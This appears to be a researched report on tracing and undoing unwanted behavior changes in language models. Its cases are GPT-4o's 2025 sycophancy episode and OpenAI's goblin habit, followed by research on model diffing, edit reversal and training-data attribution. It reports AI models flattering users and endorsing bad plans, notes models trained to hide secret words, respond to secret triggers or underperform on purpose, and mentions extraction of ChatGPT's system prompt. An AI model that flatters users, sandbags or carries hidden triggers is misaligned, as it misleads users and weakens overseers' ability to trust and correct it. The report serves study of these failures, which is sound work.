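Training still favors the candid answer with one or two adjustments, and favors flattery only with all three. Engineers who tested each adjustment separately would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and an adjustment such as fresher data may have affected the model in some other way.

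User approval also influenced which model OpenAI released. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave small groups of users different versions in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

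OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in those tests whether or not its answers are good. Selecting a model this way may have made the flattery worse, because if users liked being flattered, the tests would have favored the more flattering candidates even if none had been trained on the ratings. Removing the new reward might therefore not have prevented the flattery.

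Before the launch, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, acknowledging that some testers found the behavior "slightly" off but maintaining that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no sycophancy test among its pre-release checks, and it launched HH because the A/B results were good. Afterward it promised to add such a test and to let personality problems block a launch.

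### Why finding one ingredient is expensive

OpenAI said only that each adjustment "may have played a part". Ablating a training adjustment requires training another model without it, whereas a line of a prompt can be ablated without retraining. Removing each of k adjustments in turn takes k new training runs. Testing every combination takes 2ᵏ models, or 1,024 for ten adjustments.

Some of those models may already exist. If OpenAI trained a separate model to test each adjustment and kept the checkpoints, it could measure their sycophancy now. With three adjustments, it would have models for five of the eight combinations (none, each one alone, and all three) and would lack only the three pairs. With ten adjustments, the same kinds of models would cover 12 of the 1,024 combinations.

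In the invented example, those five models would show only that the adjustments were harmful together. Removing any one adjustment would fix the fault, as with prompt lines that do harm only in combination, so an engineer who removed only the thumbs reward might wrongly conclude that it was the sole cause.

Engineers can train fewer models by removing adjustments in groups, as they can with prompt lines, or by choosing combinations that measure several effects at once. Eight carefully chosen models are enough to estimate the separate effects of seven adjustments, but only if the adjustments don't interact, and OpenAI suspected that they did. Because training involves randomness, two runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, so engineers also need to repeat each run. Training the full recipe and ten versions that each leave out one adjustment, three times each,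 would take 33 runs.

OpenAI could have gotten evidence more easily from the rejected candidates. If some had been trained with the thumbs reward and others without it, OpenAI could have compared the two groups on the same sycophancy test. The result would still have been uncertain, because the candidates' training may have differed in other ways too.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more definitely than OpenAI did. They report that teams met on Monday, examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, also blames too much focus on short-term feedback. But by Friday the company was calling its explanation an "early assessment" and attributing the problem to several adjustments. None of these accounts mentions retraining the model without the suspected reward, so the attribution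 seems to rest on what the engineers knew about how HH was trained. They may well be right, and OpenAI did later trace another behavior, its models' habit of mentioning goblins, to one reward signal.

### What the revert gave up and what it left in place

On April 25, OpenAI announced in its release notes that GPT-4o was better at deciding when to save memories and at solving STEM problems. It had also made the model more proactive in guiding conversations. Users lost these changes on April 28 and 29. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted at the time of the release that OpenAI had published no updated benchmarks, so the size of the loss is unknown.

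OpenAI could not revert the flattery alone, as it could have if the flattery had been a separate Git commit. To keep the better STEM skills without the flattery, the company would have had to retrain the model with a different recipe.

OpenAI chose to go back to the late-March version, known internally as GG, although it was also sycophantic. On the Sunday, CEO Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were "too sycophant-y and annoying" but had "some very good parts", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the updates he meant. They report that OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in math, science and coding.

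| Version of GPT-4o | Improvements OpenAI announced | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | More recent knowledge, better analysis of images, stronger STEM skills | Not clear from Altman's remark |
| March 27 (GG) | Cleaner code, better instruction following, stronger STEM skills | Too high, according to Altman |
| April 25 (HH) | Better choice of memories to save, stronger STEM skills | High enough for OpenAI to withdraw the model |

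GG's behavior is also evidence about the cause. If the thumbs reward was added in the April update, as OpenAI described, it cannot have made the March version sycophantic, so something in earlier training must have pushed the model toward sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* mentions that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices, which may be the source.

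The ratings may not have been a new training signal, though. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. In its first statement, OpenAI said it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models in general, so earlier versions may have learned from them in a different form.

Saved memories could also have outlasted the revert, because loading the old weights would not delete memories saved while the new model was running. The April update changed when ChatGPT saved information about a user, and OpenAI found that these memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't mention removing any memories, so the old model might have kept giving flattering answers to a user whose memories recorded, for example, a supposed talent for business.

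The revert undid the April update, but GPT-4o was still not a candid model. It remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 and gave declining use as the reason. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

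### Was the system prompt to blame?

OpenAI had first publicly blamed the system prompt. After the patch, Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote", suggesting that the patch had fixed the problem.

Outsiders could check part of this because the hacker Pliny the Liberator had extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the patch. Willison (2025) published a diff of the two versions. The patch replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to "be direct" and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old instructions looked like an obvious cause of the sycophancy. xAI later blamed a similar instruction about tone for some of Grok's worst replies.

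But this diff compares the prompts from before and after the fix. To find a cause in the prompt, Willison would have needed the version ChatGPT used before April 24, when its behavior was still acceptable. Other observers reported that the line about the user's vibe was much older. OpenAI then confirmed that the line had not caused the fault and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround, and Willison corrected his post.

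An instruction that was already in the prompt can't by itself explain a sudden change in April, but the new weights can, because they arrived at the same time as the flattery. The new weights also explain why OpenAI later replaced the model, but not why an employee who worked on it blamed the system message. He may have been mistaken, or he may have meant another line that OpenAI had changed for the launch.

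The two explanations could also both be true. An instruction to match the user's tone could have been harmless with GG but harmful with HH, much as Anthropic's length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. To find out, OpenAI would have had to test each model with each prompt on the same questions.

OpenAI applied the fixes one after the other, which made part of this comparison possible. Only the prompt changed between Sunday and Monday. If the new prompt stayed in use during the revert, only the model changed between Monday and Tuesday. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes the revised prompt as the one in place after the rollback, which suggests that it did stay. In that case, asking the same set of questions on all three days would have measured what each fix contributed. The revert would also have given users the March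 model with new instructions, rather than the exact system they had before April 24.

Several people doubted that a prompt alone could have fixed the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and an operator cannot simply switch it off. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to reliably steer subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in an interview with Goldman that telling a model not to flatter may teach it to avoid only obvious flattery. If so, a test that counted compliments could show a large improvement after the patch even if the model still endorsed bad plans in a more sober tone.

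This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the patch removed much of the harm. An instruction can suppress a behavior in many conversations while the tendency remains in the weights, and that may be enough for a stopgap lasting a day or two.

Outside researchers could have tested the weights directly if they had access to HH without ChatGPT's system prompt. If the flattery persisted with no instructions, the prompt could not be the main cause. It's unclear whether researchers ever had this access. Neowin reported that the update was not yet available through OpenAI's API, while The Decoder wrote that one API endpoint always pointed to the latest ChatGPT model. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them.

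## OpenAI's goblin habit, 2025 to 2026: a trained behavior that outlived its cause

In late 2025, OpenAI's staff noticed that its models were increasingly using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "tragic little digital swamp creature". The habit did far less harm than GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI had blamed on several training adjustments released together, but OpenAI traced it to a single reward signal. By the time it found this cause, its next model was already in training and had picked up the habit too.

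### From a word count to a reward

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led the company to check the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

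A bigger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which gave the model an extra system prompt. The one called Nerdy told it to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

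(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This linked the goblins to the Nerdy personality but did not yet show that its training caused them. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, so a difference in topic could not explain a difference in scores. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

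Reinforcement learning can turn a small preference like this into a habit. It makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and with them the word "goblin", even if those answers scored well only because they were livelier in general.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number gives a fraction that rounds to it (16 of 21 does). If the reward had no real tendency either way and the datasets were independent, 21 datasets would give a result at least that lopsided about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had checked ten such rewards, the chance of at least one result like this would be about one in eight. But a coincidence is unlikely, because OpenAI already had a reason to suspect the Nerdy reward: the mentions clustered in Nerdy responses.

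### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which suggests that training under the Nerdy prompt had also changed the model's answers without it.

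This is compatible with the heavy concentration in Nerdy. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 4% to 12% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. Both rates tripled, and answers with the prompt were still 80 times as likely to mention goblins. But because almost all ChatGPT responses were written without the prompt, even a very low rate among them could produce many mentions.

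OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could carry the habit into later models. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

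An invented example shows how reusing a model's answers as training data can preserve a habit or make it grow. Suppose 2% of the answers mention a creature, and a developer keeps half of all the answers for training. If the developer chooses at random, about 2% of the kept answers will mention creatures, and a model that imitates them exactly will keep the habit at that level. If the developer instead uses a reward to help choose, and 75% of the creature answers are kept, the share rises to 3%. A second round with the same preference raises it to 4.5%. Removing the reward would stop this growth, but the habit could persist in the examples already collected.

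In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt throughout, and then tested them with other prompts. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins after training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". For the last two rows, training also penalized changes to the model's answers when it has no special system prompt.

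| Model | Training | With the training prompt | Average with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

When Zhao and colleagues trained with a generic prompt, most of the habit spread to other prompts. It spread much less when they trained with a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds similar to Nerdy. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others. This fits OpenAI's finding that the habit was concentrated in Nerdy, but makes it less likely that training under the Nerdy prompt alone produced all the goblins seen outside it.

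The reused answers may explain the rest, because if OpenAI attached them to ordinary prompts, they would have taught the habit directly as part of the model's default behavior. OpenAI did not say which prompts it used. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then continued goblin training under other prompts. The average gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If a model already has a habit by default, reinforcing it later under one prompt may therefore spread it more widely.

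These experiments show that the spread OpenAI described can happen, although Zhao and colleagues used training examples that were all meant to contain the word, while OpenAI's reward only tended to favor it. The penalty in the table also suggests that a developer could train a personality with less effect on other answers. The penalty has to be applied during training, so it could not have repaired GPT-5.5 afterward.

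### What OpenAI undid

OpenAI took action at three points: the optional personality, the training of future models and the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

| Action | What it changed | Reported effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026 | One optional system prompt | Mentions fell with GPT-5.4 Thinking | The habit in the model's weights |
| Removed the reward and filtered the training data | The training of later models | No figures | The habit in models already trained or in training |
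| Added a line to the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 | Instructions in one product | No figures | The habit in GPT-5.5's weights |

Retiring Nerdy was quick because it required no new model. If its users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. But people who liked the personality lost all of it, although only one of its verbal tics was the problem. Mentions also rose again when the next model, GPT-5.5, came out, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it.

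Removing the reward addressed the cause more directly. This small edit to the training process could not change models that had already learned from the reward, much as reverting an agent's code does not delete a file the code has written. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its habit may have come from the reward, the reused answers or both, and OpenAI did not separate their effects.

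The company also filtered out training data containing creature words. Otherwise, new models could have learned the habit from old answers even after the reward was gone. Such a filter may also remove good examples about animals, and it catches only the words someone has thought to list. OpenAI had counted goblins and gremlins in November, but it identified raccoons and pigeons only after further investigation. Any other quirks the reward had encouraged would pass through the filter unless they appeared alongside a listed word.

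OpenAI did not say whether it considered returning to an older checkpoint, as it had with GPT-4o. Going back would have been a much larger step this time because the habit was already visible in GPT-5.1 and may have started earlier, so a model without it would have been several versions old.

### The line in the Codex prompt

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something closer to a goblin. The company added an instruction to the model's prompt, which Willison (2026) quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction made an exception only for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

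Outsiders learned about this patch before its cause. OpenAI had published the prompt on GitHub with Codex's code, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) found the prohibition twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, assumed from the line that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation on April 29, a day after Wired reported on the instruction.

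OpenAI's explanation included a command for users who wanted the goblins back. The command takes the instructions for GPT-5.5 from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the edited copy. This removes both occurrences of the prohibition without changing the model's weights.

This is a one-line ablation that any Codex user can run. If the goblins return when the line is deleted, the model must still have the tendency to mention them, because both runs use the same weights. The prompt had suppressed the habit in GPT-5.5 without removing it. Removing it would require retraining, after which editing a text file could not bring it back so easily.

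OpenAI published no counts with and without the line, so the size of its effect is unknown. Some independent evidence of what GPT-5.5 did without the line comes from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, which plotted the use of creature words across GPT versions. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post that collected early reactions to the discovery, LM Arena said it used no instruction against gremlins and so saw GPT-5.5 "run free".

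Zhao and colleagues measured how well a prompt can suppress a different trained behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted every one in their test. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered the acceptance rate to 26.2%, still above the original model's rate of zero, which was the same with or without that prompt.

The Codex line also discourages harmless animal comparisons, and it may affect answers in less obvious ways. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked GPT-5.5 ten times to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. Without a system prompt, it answered "bad" every time, and with the full Codex prompt it answered "good" every time. The full prompt adds thousands of words, so finding out whether the goblin line caused the reversal would require deleting that line alone and asking again.

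### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it. The words were most common under the personality whose reward favored them, became more common during training, and appeared in the data for the next model. OpenAI also published more of its evidence than xAI did for Grok.

All of this evidence is correlational. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested the cause directly. It also did not say how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from reused answers. Finding creature words in the training data shows that GPT-5.5 had examples to learn from, but not how strongly those examples influenced it. Formal methods of training-data attribution, discussed in the next section, are meant to estimate that influence.

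A simpler experiment could have shown whether the reward favored the words themselves. Engineers could replace "goblin" in an answer with a plain word such as "nuisance" and score both versions. If the score fell, the reward favored the creature word. If it stayed the same, the reward probably favored a playful style that often included creatures. Either way, the reward could have trained the model to mention goblins, but in the second case it would also have encouraged other playful tics.

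The account is also OpenAI's own. Arena's plot supports the claim that the words became more common, but outsiders can't examine the rewards or the training data, and their own tests could easily miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes spending about an hour trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins through the API. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 always answered "giraffe". It also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about what it would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The piece took these results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on feedback, but OpenAI reported shortly afterward that a training reward was the cause.

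Those questions did not create the right conditions for the habit, which mainly involved metaphors, because naming an animal in one word leaves little room for a metaphor. One reader who had told ChatGPT to use a wry sense of humor reported goblins in every other reply of a conversation. The short tests could also have ranked the models wrongly. When the author asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did, although OpenAI found that the habit increased in newer models.

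### What later models can show

OpenAI's published figures stop at GPT-5.5. The next family of models came out on July 9, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but OpenAI has apparently released no count of creature words for it. OpenAI also did not say which model would be the first trained entirely without the Nerdy reward and with filtered data, so it is unclear whether the change to training worked.

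A fair comparison would give GPT-5.5 and a later model the same varied requests, including playful conversations and coding problems, with no instruction against mentioning creatures. If the later model still mentioned goblins as often, the habit must have had another source or survived the filter. A large drop would suggest that OpenAI's changes had worked, but it wouldn't show whether removing the reward or filtering the data had mattered more, because OpenAI made both changes together.

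## Reading a change from the weights: experiments in comparing checkpoints and reversing edits

OpenAI traced the goblin habit through its own training records, which outsiders cannot see. But with an open model, anyone can download the checkpoints from before and after an update and compare them. Researchers have found ways to compare checkpoints that are easier to read than a list of weight differences. In some experiments they worked out what a model had learned without seeing its training data, and in others they removed a single edited fact from the weights.

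### Comparing activations on unrelated text

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared these numbers before and after fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both checkpoints and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they calculated

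δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the list of activations. Differences that vary at random from sample to sample mostly cancel out in the average. What remained pointed toward the topic of the fine-tuning data, although the web text had nothing to do with it.

The researchers read δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model translate activations into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". Second, they added an enlarged copy of δ to the activations while the model answered an unrelated question. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began promoting high-growth stocks.

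The method was tested on 33 models, each fine-tuned for a known purpose, such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out each model's purpose, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic.

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
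| Activation differences, no questions of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Overfitting probably explains why the traces are so clear. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context. Removing this bias from three models made all three worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

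### Updates with many aims

Production updates rarely train a model on a single topic. Minder and colleagues found that adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade stayed at or below 2. In one model, the added text also made the false facts harder to learn, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. The broad fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant left few traces or none.

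The 91% success rate is therefore little evidence about an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, which combined several adjustments. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothetical, that model diffing could have flagged that update's sycophancy before release. It also notes that Anthropic has used model diffing on a production model, in work for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card that tracked how behavior related to recognizing evaluations emerged during training.

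A later method works better on mixed data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two checkpoints give to every possible next token. After "The weather today is", a model trained on baking might still choose "sunny" but score "cake" higher than it used to. The researchers listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each point in a set of ordinary texts, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

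A clustering method partly separated two topics in a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code. It produced a list of words for each topic, although "Cake" also appeared in the coding list. In models with deliberately implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

An auditor still has to interpret a list of words, which can be hard. If an update gave words of praise higher scores, for example, the model might have become sycophantic or merely more polite. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one correctly.

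If two models' answers differ visibly, looking inside the models may not be necessary. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' outputs. An improved version of this method did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features. But as the short goblin tests showed, comparing answers works only if some prompts bring out the changed behavior.

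### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to report what fine-tuning had taught them. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes of the same model, each trained to mention a different topic. One, for example, mentioned the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They stored each fine-tune as a LoRA adapter, which directly represents the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights.

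They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these examples. When attached to a fine-tuned model, it was meant to make that model correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the 100 remaining fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the extra adapter, answers to the same question averaged 1.21.

The skill did not carry over to other kinds of change. On models trained on invented news stories, the topic adapter scored 1.25, while an adapter trained on that task scored 4.22. Another adapter, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, got none of 100 codes right. An operator could therefore learn that a model had acquired a behavior without learning what triggers it.

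To use this method on a production update, a developer would need thousands of example fine-tunes that resemble the unknown change and have known effects. These are hard to prepare for an unexpected regression.

### Explaining the difference between versions

Even a correct explanation of a new model may describe something the old model already did. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should explain the change between versions rather than each version separately. They illustrate this with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion weights, which they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. For a message about a mild headache, the new model's answer depended most on the word "headache". But "mild" had gained the most influence compared with the old model, which fits a model that had learned to play down symptoms.

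The researchers also argue that subtracting one explanation from the other is not enough, because training can change many things unrelated to the behavior in question. They propose ten requirements, including identical measurements on both versions, results that survive rewording and repeated training, a causal test, and a placebo. The placebo here was a copy of the model fine-tuned with the same settings on correct medical advice.

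The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of its answers to 93 urgent prompts. Harmful training lowered this rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points for the drop. The placebo's interval ran from a drop of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so the content of the advice probably caused the drop, rather than medical fine-tuning in general.

The two versions differed most in the third-to-last layer. To test its effect, the researchers copied the old model's activations in that layer into the new model as it generated text. The new model's rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points, whereas doing the same in an early layer had no significant effect. Copying the new model's activations into the old model lowered the old model's rate by 18.3 points. These results are causal evidence for where the change acts, but the method is not a practical rollback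 because the operator would have to run the old model alongside the new one.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that comparing behavior is not enough, because behavioral tests reveal a shift but not its mechanism, and so cannot help predict the next one. They also point to laws such as the EU AI Act, which they read as requiring providers to document the causes of serious incidents. But an operator who can remove the responsible edit doesn't need to know the mechanism to undo the change. Anthropic, for example, fixed the length limit in Claude Code without explaining how the limit affected the model internally. The argument for finding the mechanism is stronger for checkpoints, where removing one training ingredient means training another model.

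### Finding and removing a single edited fact

Some weight changes are much smaller than a training run. Developers can change one fact in a model, such as who the chancellor of Germany is, by editing a single matrix of weights. In simplified form, the edit is

W′ = W + d kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where W is the old matrix and W′ the new one. The list of numbers k is what the matrix receives when the model reads the subject of the fact, and d is the change in output needed to produce the new answer. The superscript ᵀ means that k is written as a row.

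The added term is called a *rank-one update* because every row is a multiple of the same list, k. When the input is k, the output shifts by exactly d. An input that doesn't overlap with k gives the same output as before, but one that partly overlaps gives a partly shifted output, so the edit can also affect related facts. ROME, a widely used editing method, refines the update so that it changes the outputs for other inputs less.

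An operator who saved the added term can subtract it and get W back exactly. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in which someone has only the edited model. They used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one parts ordered by size. An edit usually has to be strong to override the old answer, so they expected to find it among the largest parts and deleted those.

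This only approximately reverses an edit. Suppose W has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 10 to the 1. The edited matrix has two parts, of sizes 11 and 2. Deleting the larger part removes the original 1 along with the added 10.

The experiment tested the method on 310 ROME edits in each of four models. The table shows how often deleting one part or 15 restored a model's old answer, and how often the edited answer remained.

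| Model | Old answer back, 1 part deleted | Old answer back, 15 parts deleted | Edited answer survived, 15 parts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 78.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.6% | 24.5% |

In GPT2-XL, the largest part was almost identical to the edit. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several parts, so the researchers had to delete more of the original matrix along with it. The newer models were also harder to restore in other ways. After the reversal, about 13% of Qwen2.5's answers matched neither the old answer nor the edited one.

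To check for side effects, the researchers ran Llama 3 on six benchmarks of language skills and general knowledge. The model did about as well after the reversal as it did with the edit in place. Because this comparison used the edited model as the baseline rather than the original, any harm from the edit itself could have remained.

Another of their tests suggests that the deletion does affect unrelated text. They deleted from zero to 15 parts of the same matrix in unedited models and had each version continue 100 Wikipedia passages. If the deletions had no effect, each passage would get only one continuation. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 different continuations per passage, and GPT-J averaged 1.37. The continuations were only five tokens long, so longer ones might have differed more often. Edited models averaged more, at 1.84 and 2.46, and the researchers suggest using this gap to detect edits.

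They could often find out what an edit had inserted, too. They trained one layer of a model on 600 edited matrices to predict the new answer, and it was right for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model. The method would reveal that someone had inserted "Glasgow", for example, but not that the edit was about the headquarters of the Greek army.

These results depend on the edit being concentrated in a few large parts of a known matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found that post-training changes nearly every matrix in a model, so a checkpoint's sycophancy is unlikely to be contained in one removable part.

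### Tracing a behavior to training examples

For a broader update, developers can try to find the training examples that caused a behavior. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure what changes, but with hundreds of thousands of examples this is far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

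I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training example, and z′ is the answer to explain.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the gradients themselves change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

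Suppose a model has one weight, the gradients for z and z′ are −2 and −3, and H is 4. The influence is (−3) × (−2) / 4 = 1.5. It is positive because increasing the weight lowers the loss on both examples, so removing z should make the model slightly worse at predicting z′.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. The simplest leaves H out and compares gradients. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train large models that far. Scoring examples one at a time can also miss interactions between them.

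Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates by removing every sentence with a certain property from the training data, such as a particular use of "himself" or "herself". They trained one small GPT-2-type model with those sentences and one without, then checked whether the influence scores for that grammar pointed to the removed sentences. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property.

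The same researchers summarize earlier work on larger models, which had mixed results. In models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones only 30% to 55% of the time. In another study, a keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several findings that influence scores can be only weakly related to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data. A high score is therefore a reason to retrain without an example, but it doesn't prove that the example caused the behavior.

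### Retraining OLMo 2 without the suspected data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out this kind of retraining on OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI had trained the model on 378,341 pairs of answers to prefer the accepted answer in each pair to the rejected one. After this preference training, the model still usually refused harmful requests. But when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" to a harmful request, it complied about 7% of the time. The checkpoint from before preference training almost never did.

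Nobody had planted this behavior, which makes it a more realistic test than most in this field. Xiao and Aranguri found it by grouping changes in the model's answers with training pairs that pushed in a similar direction. One group contained harmful requests for which the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. An automated process had sampled the answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, apparently labeling some pairs the wrong way around.

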